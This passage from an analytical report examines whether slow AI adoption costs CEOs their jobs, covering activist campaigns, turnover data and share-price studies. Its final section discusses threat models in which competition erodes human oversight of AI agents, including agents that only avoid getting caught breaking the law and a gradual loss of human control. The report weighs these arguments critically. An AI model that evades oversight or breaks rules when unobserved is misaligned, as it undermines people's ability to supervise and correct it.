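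Goldberg's departure from Tripadvisor is the closest case so far to a CEO losing the job after an investor complained about slow technology adoption. However, the company's results were poor enough to explain the departure without that complaint. Revenue from continuing operations fell by 11% in the third quarter of 2026. Tripadvisor also wrote down the value of its hotel business and some smaller units by $369.5 million, which it blamed partly on changes in online search that were sending it fewer visitors. A better AI product might have kept some of those visitors, but it is unclear how many.

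Tripadvisor's shares lost 23% around the announcement, according to La Tribune de l'Hôtellerie's *États-Unis* (2026), but the company reported weak results at the same time, so the share price doesn't settle the question either. Tripadvisor has not named a successor, so it is too early to tell whether the next CEO will adopt AI faster.

### Irenic and Snap

Irenic Capital Management, a smaller fund, wanted the social media company Snap to use AI to cut costs and sell more advertising. In *Irenic Sends Letter to Snap Inc. Co-Founder and CEO Evan Spiegel* (2026), published on March 31, the fund pointed out that $1 invested when Snap first listed its shares was now worth 23 cents, and that Snap's staff had grown from about 3,000 before the pandemic to more than 5,200. It cited Block, a payments company that had announced a 40% workforce cut while adopting AI, as a model. Irenic also argued that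 AI "can and should replace many existing roles", according to Dixon, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Investor Activists Are Now Targeting Your AI Strategy*.

At the same time, Irenic told Snap to find outside funding for Specs, its augmented-reality glasses, or close the project. Snap was spending about $500 million a year on Specs and had spent more than $3.5 billion in total. The fund therefore favored technology that would soon raise profits, as earlier activists seem to have done, and was not asking for faster adoption in general.

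Two weeks after the letter, Snap announced that it would cut about 1,000 jobs, or 16% of its workforce, and leave another 300 positions unfilled (Fortune, 2026). The company expected to save more than $500 million a year, according to Entrepreneur's *Snap Is Cutting 1,000 Jobs After an Activist Investor Said It ‘Over-Hired’*. Two weeks is a short time to plan such a large cut, and months earlier Spiegel had said the company was at a "crucible moment" and called for it to become profitable. Irenic may have affected the timing or size of the cuts, but Snap might well have made them anyway.

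Spiegel was in little danger of dismissal. He and his co-founder, Bobby Murphy, control Snap through a special class of voting shares, according to Bloomberg's *Snap Attracts Activist Investor Irenic in Call for Changes* (2026). Irenic acknowledged in its letter that shareholders like it could not vote for directors and could only try to persuade Spiegel. Snap's response is therefore not evidence that CEOs adopt AI to save their jobs. Spiegel's large shareholding gave him a different reason to listen.

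Snap's shares rose by 14.4% on the day of the letter, compared with an average gain of about 5% around the start of a campaign. Investors were responding to a long list of proposals, including share buybacks and the closure of Specs, so the gain does not show how much they valued faster AI adoption. The pressure on Snap continued after the job cuts. Randian Capital, another investor, had asked the company on April 1 to make better use of AI, and by early May it wanted Snap to put itself up for sale.

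### Elliott and the London Stock Exchange Group

The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), which earns much of its revenue from financial data, faced a different complaint. Reuters' *Elliott pushes for divestments, 5 billion pound buyback at LSE Group* (2026) reports that LSEG's shares had fallen more than 30% in a year, partly because of a worldwide sell-off in software companies. Investors feared that AI would make these companies' products less valuable. Elliott Management appeared to think these fears were exaggerated, according to Dixon and colleagues. Elliott wanted LSEG to explain better how its data and AI projects would help it grow.

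Elliott also wanted LSEG to buy back £5 billion of its shares within a year and to review which businesses it should keep. On February 26 LSEG announced a £3 billion buyback, its largest ever, and its shares rose more than 9%, according to Reuters' *LSEG investors welcome $4.1 billion buyback, eye more share-boosting moves* (2026). The next day Elliott Management (2026) welcomed the company's "improved communication of its AI strategy". In July LSEG was still under pressure from Elliott but described their talks as constructive, according to Aripaka and Indyk's *LSEG narrows revenue forecast, says it had "constructive" dialogue with Elliott*.

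This campaign provides little evidence about slow adoption, because Elliott's complaint was about how LSEG explained its plans. It suggests that a company can reduce pressure from investors partly by describing its AI work more clearly, as one would expect from the study of CEOs' shareholder letters.

### Other campaigns, and the question of overspending

Many other campaigns linked to AI asked companies to sell something to the AI industry. Starboard urged Riot Platforms, a bitcoin miner, to use its Texas electricity supply for AI data centers. Palliser Capital argued that the Japanese food company Ajinomoto was charging too little for a film used in making AI processors. Palliser also wanted Toto, best known for its toilets, to do more with its chip-manufacturing business. Roughneen describes all of these campaigns as part of a growing trend, but the CEOs could meet the demands without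 using AI in their own companies.

Anson Funds came closer to pressing for adoption. In March 2025 it won a seat on the board of the dating company Match for a former television executive, in a campaign that Roughneen describes as partly about AI. It has also worked with the film studio Lionsgate on how to adopt AI, but that work appears to be cooperative rather than a punishment for slow adoption.

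Activists have so far mostly pressed companies to adopt AI faster, and have rarely attacked them for spending too much on it. Tom Miles, a senior banker at Morgan Stanley, thought such attacks would become more common if companies could not show returns (Miles, Rosewater and Williams, *Activist Investors Are Holding Boards Accountable for AI Strategy*). Barclays (2026) expects activists to keep demanding faster adoption. Other shareholders may still sell because of overspending. The finance professor Dirk Jenter thinks that large AI investments with little short-term return put company leaders under considerable pressure.

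Most claims that AI is driving a wave of activism come from people who sell advice to worried companies. Miles and his co-authors work on mergers and on defending companies against activists. Dixon and colleagues work at Edelman Smithfield, which advises companies on communicating with investors, and they recommend clearer communication about AI. Their descriptions of individual campaigns can still be accurate, and they admit that AI activism is at an early stage. But neither group counts the campaigns over slow adoption, so it is hard to tell whether three prominent cases represent many others.

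### A record year for new CEOs

Companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, mid-sized and small US companies, appointed 168 new CEOs in 2025, the most in more than 15 years, according to Zillman (2026) in *The AI era is turning Corporate America into a CEO churn machine*. Zillman attributes the count to Spencer Stuart, while Small (2026), in *CEOs of Major Companies Are Being Replaced at a Record Pace*, attributes the same number to Russell Reynolds. Both firms earn fees for finding new executives, so they benefit when boards think AI requires a different kind of CEO.

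The number is less striking than it sounds:

168 ÷ 1,500 = 11.2%

That is close to the 11.7% average in Jenter and Lewellen's older sample. The figures are not exactly comparable, because one counts appointments and the other departures, but they suggest that turnover in 2025 was high only compared with the unusually quiet years before it. One likely reason, which Zillman mentions, is that boards put off CEO changes during the pandemic and later caught up.

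The share of departures that were forced has risen more clearly. By exechange's count, it was 21.9% in 2021, 32.4% in 2022, 40.0% in 2023, 41.6% in 2024 and 39.8% in 2025. exechange links the last two figures to generative AI and to boards' desire for "AI-ready" leaders, but does not test that explanation. Most of the increase came before 2024. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so boards in 2023 had little time to decide that a CEO was slow to adopt generative AI. exechange also relies partly on the share price to classify a departure as forced, so its figures can rise when more companies perform badly.

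### How many departures could activists explain?

Thirty-two US CEOs resigned within a year of an activist campaign in 2025, according to Barclays data that Zillman cites. Estimating how many would have left anyway helps in judging how many left because of activists.

There were 115 US campaigns in 2024, according to Axios' *Activist investors help to oust record number of CEOs* (2025), and the number rose by 23% in 2025:

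campaigns in 2025: 115 × 1.23 = about 141

resignations per campaign: 32 ÷ 141 = 23%

resignations expected at the ordinary rate: 141 × 0.112 = about 16

Activists choose companies that are doing badly, where CEOs are more likely to leave anyway. At the 18.7% rate that Jenter and Lewellen found in the worst-performing tenth of companies, about 26 of the 32 CEOs would have left without a campaign, and activists would account for about 6 departures. Without this adjustment for poor performance, campaigns appear to have doubled the number of departures, adding about 16.

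They estimate that, at equal share performance, an activist's arrival raises the chance of a CEO's departure by 5.6 percentage points, which implies a similar figure of about 8 additional departures across 141 campaigns.

These numbers are rough. Some of the CEOs who resigned in 2025 had faced campaigns that began in 2024, when there were fewer campaigns. More than one fund can also target the same company, as happened at Snap, so probably fewer than 141 companies were targeted. Both problems make the true resignation rate higher than 23%.

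The share of activist campaigns that concern slow AI adoption is unknown. If it were one in five, and those campaigns were as likely as any others to lead to a CEO's departure, they would cause only one or two extra departures a year in the US, too few to explain the record number of new CEOs.

Activists may have a larger effect on companies they have not yet targeted than on those they have. Axios reports that boards at Boeing, Nike, Intel and other companies changed their leadership in 2024 before any activist started a public campaign. A count of departures after campaigns leaves out these cases, as well as CEOs who adopt AI quickly to avoid becoming targets.

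Axios reports that Barclays counted 27 resignations in 2024, a record at the time. If that figure also covers only the US, resignations followed about 23% of campaigns in both years. The increase to 32 would then have come from more campaigns, with about the same risk of resignation in each. The 2024 record also came before most of the campaigns over AI. The departures Axios highlights include those at the potato processor Lamb Weston and the department store chain Kohl's, neither of which has an obvious link to AI.

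### Departures that people have linked to AI

The table classifies the main cases in which companies or journalists connected AI with a change of CEO.

| Company | Connection with AI | Type of departure |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Investors were impatient with the results of its AI plans, according to Zillman | Unclear |
| Walmart | The departing CEO said his successor was better placed to lead an AI transformation | Retirement |
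| Target | The company promoted its new CEO's ease with AI | Unclear |
| Tripadvisor | An activist had complained about slow adoption | Unclear, with signs of pressure |

No company in these cases acknowledged dismissing its CEO for slow adoption, but companies seldom acknowledge such reasons. Between 2017 and 2025, about 31% of the announcements that exechange studied gave no reason for the CEO's departure, and only 20% cited performance, often indirectly.

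Adobe's longtime CEO, Shantanu Narayen, announced his departure in March 2026, when the company's shares had fallen 25% since the start of the year. Zillman attributes the departure at least partly to investors' frustration over AI. But Adobe was already selling AI products, and investors were disappointed by how little revenue these products brought in. Shares were also falling at other software companies that charge for each user, because customers who automate work may need fewer licenses. Narayen may therefore have suffered from an industry-wide slump, which a CEO who adopted AI faster would also have faced. Jenter and Kanaan found that CEO dismissals are more common during such slumps.

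Doug McMillon left Walmart in January 2026, by all accounts voluntarily. When he explained the decision, he called his successor, John Furner, "uniquely capable" of leading the company through its next transformation, which he expected AI to drive. This fits Eisfeldt and Kuhnen's idea that an industry can come to need skills a good CEO lacks, but it is not evidence that Walmart's board thought McMillon had been slow to adopt technology.

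*AI is changing the CEO's role* (Wahba, 2026) reports that Walmart and Target both emphasized that their new CEOs were comfortable with AI. This is relevant to the successors test, but when investors are enthusiastic about AI, a company has good reason to describe a new CEO this way whether or not it then adopts AI faster.

Google is a counterexample. Wahba describes it as a former laggard in generative AI, yet its CEO, Sundar Pichai, kept his job and turned the company into a serious competitor to OpenAI. Pichai had unusual protection because the founders of Google's parent company, Alphabet, control most of its votes. The company also stayed highly profitable. A CEO with weaker profits and no controlling shareholders might not have had time to catch up.

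Nvidia's removal of Jensen Huang in November 2026 does not belong in the table, because the dispute was not about slow adoption. The activist Bill Ackman accused Nvidia's board of panicking over headlines (Compton, 2026, *Bill Ackman blasts Nvidia's board over Jensen Huang's ouster, says it 'panicked'*).

### What CEOs and investors tell pollsters

In *Global AI Confessions Report*, a 2025 Harris Poll survey of about 500 CEOs in the US and Europe, 74% said they could lose their job within two years if they did not deliver measurable business gains from AI. The survey was conducted for Dataiku, which sells software for building AI systems and so benefits if CEOs believe their jobs depend on AI.

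At the 2025 rate of turnover, only about 21% of CEOs would leave over two years for any reason. The CEOs may still be right, since they were describing what would happen if they failed to deliver gains from AI, and most may expect to succeed. But failing to deliver gains is different from being slow. A CEO who waits a year and then chooses a system that works may have delivered gains, while one who spends heavily on AI and gets little in return has not.

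In the same survey, 70% of CEOs expected another CEO to be ousted by the end of the year because of a failed AI strategy or a crisis caused by AI. The question combines the risk of falling behind with the risk of an accident, so the answers don't show which worried CEOs more.

In an Edelman Smithfield survey, more than 300 institutional investors ranked faster AI-related growth than competitors as the most important AI-related reason to invest. This supports the idea that investors compare companies on the results of their AI adoption, but the published findings do not show whether they would vote against a CEO who fell behind.

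CEOs' fears may speed up AI adoption even if they are exaggerated. A CEO who reads that three-quarters of other CEOs feel at risk, and that activists are looking for slow adopters, may move faster without any pressure from the company's own board or shareholders.

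## Stock prices, profits and the pace of AI adoption, 2023 to 2026

A CEO who adopts AI slowly is most at risk if the company's profits or share price soon fall behind those of faster competitors. So far, there is little sign that slow adopters fall behind this quickly. AI often costs more than it brings in at first, so a slow adopter may even report higher profits for a time.

### Measuring adoption

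Companies do not have to report how much AI they use, so researchers estimate it. The crudest method is to look for keywords. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a paper on US banks, counts a bank as an adopter if its quarterly filing contains at least one term from a list that includes "generative AI" and "digital transformation". A bank that mentioned generative AI only to say it had banned the technology would therefore count as an adopter.

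Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a more careful method in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*. They extracted the paragraphs about AI from 510 large US companies' annual reports from 2016 to 2025. An AI model then scored each company for each year on a scale from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI is central to the company's strategy and built into its operations).

The law forbids companies from making materially false statements in these reports, which discourages exaggeration, but companies can still leave things out. Apple scored 1 every year, although it sells products with AI features. The restaurant chain Chipotle fell from 4 in 2018 to 1 in 2020, which may reflect a change in what it wrote more than in what it used. Averages are more reliable than individual scores. Across industries, the scores had a correlation of 0.76 with a US Census Bureau survey of AI use.

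The share of companies scoring 4 or 5 (at least full production use) rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025. It was 62% in the technology sector, but slow adoption was still normal in most industries. About 85% of banks scored 3, so a bank that used AI in only a few products or processes was typical.

Adobe scored 5 every year from 2017. That is another reason to doubt that its CEO, Shantanu Narayen, left because the company had been slow to adopt AI.

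### Worse first, better later

In a J-curve, results get worse before they get better. A company adopting AI has to pay for data systems, training and reorganization before it gets most of the benefit, as companies did with earlier computer systems.

Yu and colleagues looked for this pattern in net profit margins (profit as a share of revenue). They compared each company with itself in other years and removed changes that affected all companies at once. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the margin at each score and the margin at a score of 1. An asterisk marks differences that are unlikely to be due to chance.

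| Score | Use of AI | Technology companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Exploration | 2.8 | −1.7 |
| 3 | Some products or processes | 2.7* | −2.7* |
| 4 | Full production use | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 5 | Deep integration | 5.0* | 12.6* |

Outside technology, margins dipped at first as scores rose, then climbed above their starting level. Revenue per employee was also about 4% lower at scores of 2 and 3 than at a score of 1, and it was no higher at a score of 5 than at 1. Technology companies showed no initial dip.

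The rise at the end of the curve is uncertain because only 19 companies outside technology had reached a score of 5. Some of them may have adopted AI heavily because they expected unusually large gains from it, or because high profits let them afford it. The dip is also uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant when Yu and colleagues compared companies only with others in the same sector and year. The gains from deep integration remained in that comparison.

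The curve also plots levels of adoption rather than years, so it does not show how long a company stays in the dip or whether every company comes out of it. Many may still be in it. Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes business, cites an Atlanta Federal Reserve study in which about 90% of executives thought AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies (Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, 2026). Help Net Security's *When companies get specific about AI, revenue growth looks different* describes another study that found no link between public signs of AI adoption and operating margins.

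### When a cautious CEO would look worse

An invented example shows what a J-curve could mean for a CEO's job. Two companies start with profit margins of 10%. One adopts AI immediately, and its margin falls to 7% for two years, then rises to 13%. The other waits, and its margin stays at 10%.

Boards give the oldest of the last three years about a third of the weight of the latest, as Jenter and Lewellen found. If results from two years ago count two-thirds as much, the board's view of a company is:

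weighted margin = (latest year + ⅔ × year before + ⅓ × year before that) ÷ 2

| End of year | Fast adopter's margin | Fast adopter's weighted margin | Slow adopter's weighted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 8.5% | 10% |
| 2 | 7% | 7.5% | 10% |
| 3 | 13% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 13% | 12% | 10% |

The fast adopter's CEO looks worse than the slow adopter's for the first two years and looks better only from the fourth year on. If AI never raises the fast adopter's profits, its CEO never pulls ahead.

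A cautious CEO may be most at risk after the company starts adopting. If the slow adopter starts in year 3 and has the same two-year dip, its weighted margin is 7.5% by the end of year 4, against 12% for its competitor, and the board sees the cost of adopting and the cost of having waited at the same time. A late start could also be cheaper, with a shallower dip, if the technology has improved and other companies' mistakes are known by then.

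Share prices could shorten this delay, because investors who expect AI to raise profits can value a company that is slow to adopt it less, years before its profits suffer. The next step is to check whether they do.

### Do investors value fast adopters more?

Yu and colleagues found that technology companies with scores of 2 to 5 had a Tobin's q 13% to 15% higher than those with a score of 1. A gap that large could matter to a CEO.

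But most of the gap seems to reflect investors' enthusiasm for whole sectors. When Yu and colleagues compared technology companies with others in the same sector and year, the advantage disappeared. Adding up their published coefficients gives a q about 3% lower at a score of 3 than at a score of 1, and about 15% lower at a score of 5. Yu and colleagues do not give a margin of error for these sums, and few technology companies still scored 1 by 2025. The result is therefore weak evidence that investors dislike fast adopters, but better evidence that they did not pay a large premium for companies ahead of their direct competitors.

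Outside the technology sector, scores of 2 to 4 made no significant difference to q. Companies with a score of 5 had a lower q, largely because of falls at Align Technology, a dental company, and Paycom, a payroll company, both of which had other problems.

Any comparison of this kind also has to account for how early adopters differed from other companies before they adopted AI. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of OpenAI's chatbot for large organizations. All the researchers worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors. The table shows 2024 medians for listed US companies.

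| | Adopters | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,275 million | $210 million |
| Market value | $4,997 million | $316 million |
| R&D spending | $113 million | $10 million |

Adopters had also spent more per employee on R&D, administration and sales by 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Chatterji and colleagues treat this spending partly as a measure of organizational capital, which Brynjolfsson and Hitt found mattered for earlier computers. If well-organized companies adopt first, they may be worth more for reasons that have little to do with AI. The comparison group is also imperfect because it includes companies that use a competitor's AI.

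Among organizations that had signed up for the AI system by June 2025, the amount of text it produced grew about fourfold by March 2026. Those using it most intensively had higher market values per employee than others of similar size in the same industry, but Chatterji and colleagues did not test whether profits or share prices improved after a company adopted the system.

### Exposure is not adoption

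In the best-known early result on AI and share prices, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) found that companies whose workforces were highly exposed to generative AI had abnormal returns 5% higher than others in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. To measure exposure, they assessed 19,265 work tasks and classified 14% as directly exposed, according to a summary of their paper, *Generative AI and Firm Values*. They combined the task ratings into a score for each occupation, and the occupation scores into a score for each company.

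Exposure measures what AI could do for a company, not how quickly the company adopts it. Suppose two insurers each employ 1,000 people to process claims, and AI could do most of that work. They are equally exposed, even if one installs AI next year and the other waits five years. Investors could not have known about that difference in the two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, so both insurers' shares would have risen.

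The 5% gain was therefore a reward for having an opportunity, not for taking it quickly. Slow adopters still face a risk, because a company that never uses the opportunity should eventually lose the gain. Eisfeldt and colleagues found that exposed companies later advertised fewer of the affected jobs and became more profitable, but this does not show how the slowest of them fared.

Later research has mostly continued to measure exposure. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) estimates how closely each company's shares follow a common AI factor in the stock market. Companies with high exposure outperformed those with low exposure, especially around the release of major AI models.

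Exposure to AI can also lower a company's share price. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), a small exploratory study, examined share price moves around news about AI agents on February 24, 2026. Shares fell most at companies whose revenue the technology most directly threatened. Such a company could adopt AI early and still lose its customers, so a fall in its shares is not a penalty for slow adoption.

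### Announcements of AI projects and layoffs

Event studies of AI announcements come closer to measuring adoption, and they find little reward for it:

- **Europe.** Keil, Martin and Schiereck, in *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies*, examined 526 announcements by large companies from 2015 to 2024. The average abnormal return was −0.176% over three days, which is statistically significant but would cost a company worth €10 billion only about €18 million.
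- **UK.** Kurter and Bhatti, in *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns*, examined 138 announcements by 53 FTSE 100 companies from 2019 to 2023. The average return was slightly positive but indistinguishable from zero.
- **US.** Ma reports that announcements of AI investment did not consistently raise share prices in research with colleagues.

As with earlier computer projects, these studies leave out companies that announced nothing.

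Some executives have tried to show a quick return on AI by cutting jobs. Ma and colleagues found that companies' shares barely moved, on average, when they announced layoffs linked to AI, and in more than half of the cases the reaction was negative or close to zero. Block's shares jumped, which may be why the activist fund Irenic held the company up as a model for Snap. Ma thinks one reason for the weak reactions is that layoffs turn the remaining employees against AI, which makes it less useful. Ma's evidence for this is a correlation between productivity and what employees write about AI in online reviews of their employers.

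Journalists have described a harsher reaction. CNBC followed 23 companies that had linked layoffs to AI, and by May 15, 2026, 13 of them were trading lower, by an average of about 25%, according to the newsletter Briefs. But if each company's shares were equally likely to rise or fall, 13 or more of the 23 would fall about a third of the time. The count also isn't adjusted for movements in the market or in each industry. Salesforce's fall of about 32%, for example, was part of a wider fall in software shares.

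Goldman Sachs found that shares fell by about 2% on average after companies attributed layoffs to automation or restructuring, according to Particle News' *Goldman Sachs finds AI layoff announcements now drive stock declines*. These companies' debt, interest costs and capital spending had grown faster than their peers', and their profits had grown more slowly. Investors may have been reacting to weak finances that the layoffs revealed. Even so, these companies gained little by describing their cuts as progress with AI.

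### Exaggerated claims

Investors have sometimes bid up a company's shares just for adopting an AI label. Shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose by more than 600% after it announced that it would become "NewBird AI", according to Yu and colleagues. Shares also rose in companies that took dotcom names in the late 1990s.

Among large companies, talk about AI seems to have less effect. A student project by Kanzian and Klotzke (2026), *How Do AI Focus and Management Stance Influence the Valuation*, found that S&P 500 companies that wrote more about AI in their annual reports had a higher Tobin's q. But writing about it more positively brought no short-term abnormal return. The study reported by Help Net Security found that none of the public signs of AI adoption it examined predicted abnormal returns over the next four months. That result cannot rule out an earlier reward or penalty, because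 share prices may already have reflected the companies' adoption.

This is evidence that investors often ignore AI claims, a milder response than punishing false ones. *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings* separates concrete statements about AI from speculative ones, as a test of exaggeration must. It opens with the claim that the recent AI boom has led the market to reward adopters and penalize laggards, but its data end in 2018 and cannot confirm this.

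### Funds that use AI

Investors' own use of AI may change how they treat a company whose caution brings benefits only later. In *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment*, Huang and You studied US mutual funds from 2010 to 2023. They counted a fund as using AI from the quarter it first hired a manager with AI expertise.

After that, the funds' trades became better at predicting companies' earnings over the next four quarters but worse at predicting earnings nine to twelve quarters ahead. Annual portfolio turnover rose from about 60% to 81%, so the typical holding period fell from about 20 months to 15. Similar funds without AI expertise showed no significant change in turnover. The shift also appeared among shares that a fund held both before and after the change, so buying different companies does not fully explain it.

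Huang and You give two reasons for the shift. First, AI learns best from plentiful data, and there are far more short-term results than long-term ones. Second, a fund that correctly predicts next quarter's profits can make money within months, while a prediction about profits in three years leaves it exposed to many other events. They regard the shift as a rational use of the technology.

Where AI-using funds owned more of a company, its share price contained more information about near-term earnings and less about long-term earnings. The company's investment also responded less to its Tobin's q, perhaps because managers found the share price a less useful guide.

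This could favor slow adopters in the early part of a J-curve, because such funds would detect a fast adopter's falling profits more readily than its later gains. It would hurt a company whose caution costs money now but prevents an accident in three years. However, most of the data predate generative AI, and newer systems may be better at long-term analysis.

### News of a delay

The share price test requires news that a company will adopt AI later than investors expected. None of these studies includes such news, so nobody has properly run the test for AI. The nearest case is Apple, whose shares fell notably in June 2025 when the AI features in its product announcements underwhelmed investors, according to Yu and colleagues. But those features were for customers, so the episode resembles a disappointing product launch more than slow use of AI inside a company.

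Apple's caution about AI had earlier looked like a weakness, but it seemed to protect the stock when investors worried about an AI bubble at the end of 2025 and the start of 2026. Apple's shares held up better in that period than those of several large companies that had spent heavily on AI.

Investors also reacted when AI executives called for slower development of the technology. The Nasdaq, a US share index with many technology companies, fell 1% on September 14, 2026, after the executives' call (CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*, 2026). A daily fall of that size is common, and slower development would hurt companies that sell AI more than companies that are slow to use it.

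Researchers could run the test by searching companies' calls with analysts for announcements of postponed or restricted AI projects, and measuring abnormal returns on those days. They would need to record the stated reason, since investors learn different things from a delay over safety and a delay over a failed system. The sample would probably be small, because companies seldom announce such delays.

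## Would the pressure override caution about autonomous AI agents?

An autonomous AI agent carries out multi-step tasks without a person approving each step. A cautious company can require that approval, but must then pay people to check the agent's work and wait while they do it. Some AI risk researchers think competition will eventually end this caution even where no board or investor objects to it, because companies that supervise their agents closely will lose business to companies that do not.

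### The selection argument

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes companies giving AI agents more autonomy in small steps. A company first checks its agent's work carefully. After months or years without a correction, it drops the checks to save money. It then replaces detailed instructions with open-ended goals, such as creating a new marketing campaign, and may give the agent access to bank accounts or the power to hire and fire. Hendrycks expects companies that resist these steps to lose out to those that do not.

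A clean record is weaker evidence than a manager may assume. If reviewers find no errors in 500 of an agent's decisions, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.6%, because an agent that bad would pass the test about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.006)⁵⁰⁰ = 5%

At 1,000 decisions a week, an error rate of 0.6% would mean six errors a week. A company could therefore drop its checks in good faith but too early.

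Hendrycks bases the argument on natural selection, which requires only three conditions, set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these requires genes, so Hendrycks applies them to AI agents. He concludes that agents with weaker constraints will spread, because an agent that must merely avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it.

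Companies can also meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Some supervise their AI agents more closely than others, most keep roughly the same policy from year to year, and those that spend less on supervision may grow faster.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give economic reasons to expect the pressure to override caution. They think AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions than managers about investments and supply chains. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of computing power, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Employing people also involves taxes and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. Once companies expect to automate a job, they have less reason to train people for it, so human alternatives get weaker even before the AI is ready. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that strict human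 oversight could leave a company unable to compete.

If they are right, boards that fire slow CEOs only speed up a change that competitors would force on the company anyway.

### What a company needs to survive

The economic part of this argument dates back at least to Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road had gas stations. Soon only the people on that road would still be traveling, and an observer might credit them with foresight. In the same way, a market can favor companies that happen to do what is profitable, whatever their managers intended.

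But Alchian's version is less threatening to cautious companies than the later ones. A company needs only positive profits to survive, not the highest profits, and it only has to do well relative to its actual competitors. Alchian compares this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. If most companies in an industry supervise their agents, doing so puts none of them at a disadvantage.

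Markets also reward a company's total profit rather than any one practice. Suppose supervising AI agents costs a company 1% of its revenue, but it pays its suppliers 3% of revenue less than a competitor does. The company is still more profitable than the competitor, so a market that selects for profit will favor it even though it supervises its agents.

The most profitable strategy can also change. In Alchian's example, if someone moves the gas to a different road, travelers who had been stranded there can set off again. Similarly, a new law or a series of expensive accidents could favor companies that had kept their agents under close control.

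Alchian also warned against reading too much into survival. He cited a calculation by the mathematician Émile Borel about two million Parisians who pair off to toss coins, with each pair playing until they are even again. After ten years at one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, purely by luck. Similarly, if disastrous accidents are rare, most companies that let their agents act unchecked will go years without one, and their success will look like proof that checks were unnecessary.

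### How quickly cautious companies would shrink

Studies of manufacturing suggest that markets are slow to replace less efficient companies. In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) found only a weak link between a company's productivity and its growth in France, Germany, the UK and the US. Industries became more productive mostly because companies learned, and less because better companies displaced worse ones. In *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, Secchi (2010) reports a similar result for Italian and French companies. The more efficient ones earned higher profits year after year but grew hardly any faster.

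A simple calculation shows how much depends on the difference in growth. Suppose cautious companies hold half of a market and their sales stay flat, while the sales of less cautious companies grow by 2% a year. The cautious companies' share after ten years is:

1 ÷ (1 + 1.02¹⁰) = 45%

If the less cautious companies grow by 10% a year, it is:

1 ÷ (1 + 1.10¹⁰) = 28%

These growth rates are illustrative. The table extends the calculation.

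| Growth gap | Cautious share after 3 years | After 10 years | Years until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | 49% | 45% | 111 |
| 10 points a year | 43% | 28% | 23 |

With a gap of 2 points, cautious companies would survive for generations, during which the technology would change many times. With a gap of 10 points, they would become a minority within about a decade, as Hendrycks and Kulveit et al. fear.

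The manufacturing studies make a small gap more plausible, but they cover a period before AI agents. Dosi and colleagues also found that changes in a company's relative productivity affected its growth more than the level did, and that selection was stronger among small and medium-sized companies. *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) found that growth among new US companies depended mainly on productivity, especially changes in productivity, and hardly at all on profitability. A start-up whose agents suddenly made it much more productive might therefore take customers faster than the averages suggest, even before it made much profit.

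A large gap in growth would endanger the CEO's job long before it endangered the company. If a cautious company grew 10 points a year more slowly than a competitor that started with the same sales, its sales would be 25% lower after three years, and few boards would overlook that. With a gap of 2 points, sales would be only 6% lower, which a board could easily attribute to other causes.

### When competition made technology safer

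Some dangerous technologies have become safer in competitive markets. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* gives aviation and nuclear power as examples. Airlines compete partly on safety, and one that neglects it may not survive. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, although early critics expected competition to erode its safety standards. Customers' preferences, strict regulation and liability for accidents can all make safety profitable.

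Boudry and Friederich concede that AI will be harder to regulate. It has so many uses that regulators may not foresee every danger, whereas a nuclear reactor can fail in only a limited number of well-understood ways. Engineers also understand much less about how AI systems work than about how aircraft work.

Boudry and Friederich's main objection to Hendrycks is that AI development resembles breeding domestic animals more than evolution in the wild. Developers decide which systems to copy, and they can choose obedient ones. This is a good reason to doubt that competition must produce selfish AI, but developers' control over which systems get copied does little to protect human oversight. If companies want agents that act without asking, developers will deliberately produce them. Boudry and Friederich point out that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since people have bred some dogs to be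 aggressive.

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios describe many ways a loss of human control could reinforce itself, but leave out the ways people could slow or reverse it. Jedlička expects AI to provoke conflict and organized opposition. A strike or a consumer boycott could make close supervision the more profitable policy. Nobody can predict how strong this opposition would be, so the argument weakens the claim that loss of control is inevitable more than the claim that the pressure exists.

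### Failing alone and failing with others

Practices can spread through an industry much faster than companies go bankrupt, because managers copy each other. Alchian thought uncertainty gives them good reason to, since they cannot work out the best policy but can see which companies are succeeding. Copying also protects them from blame, since a manager who makes an unusual choice and turns out to be wrong has no excuse.

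Two later theories explain why this protection matters to a manager's career. In the first, from David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), able managers receive useful information about an investment, which tends to lead them to the same conclusion, while less able managers receive only noise. Employers cannot observe ability, so they judge managers partly by whether they made the same choices as others. If two managers lose money on the same investment, they may have shared bad luck, but a manager who loses money alone looks more likely to have received only noise. A manager may therefore copy a competitor despite having information that the competitor is wrong.

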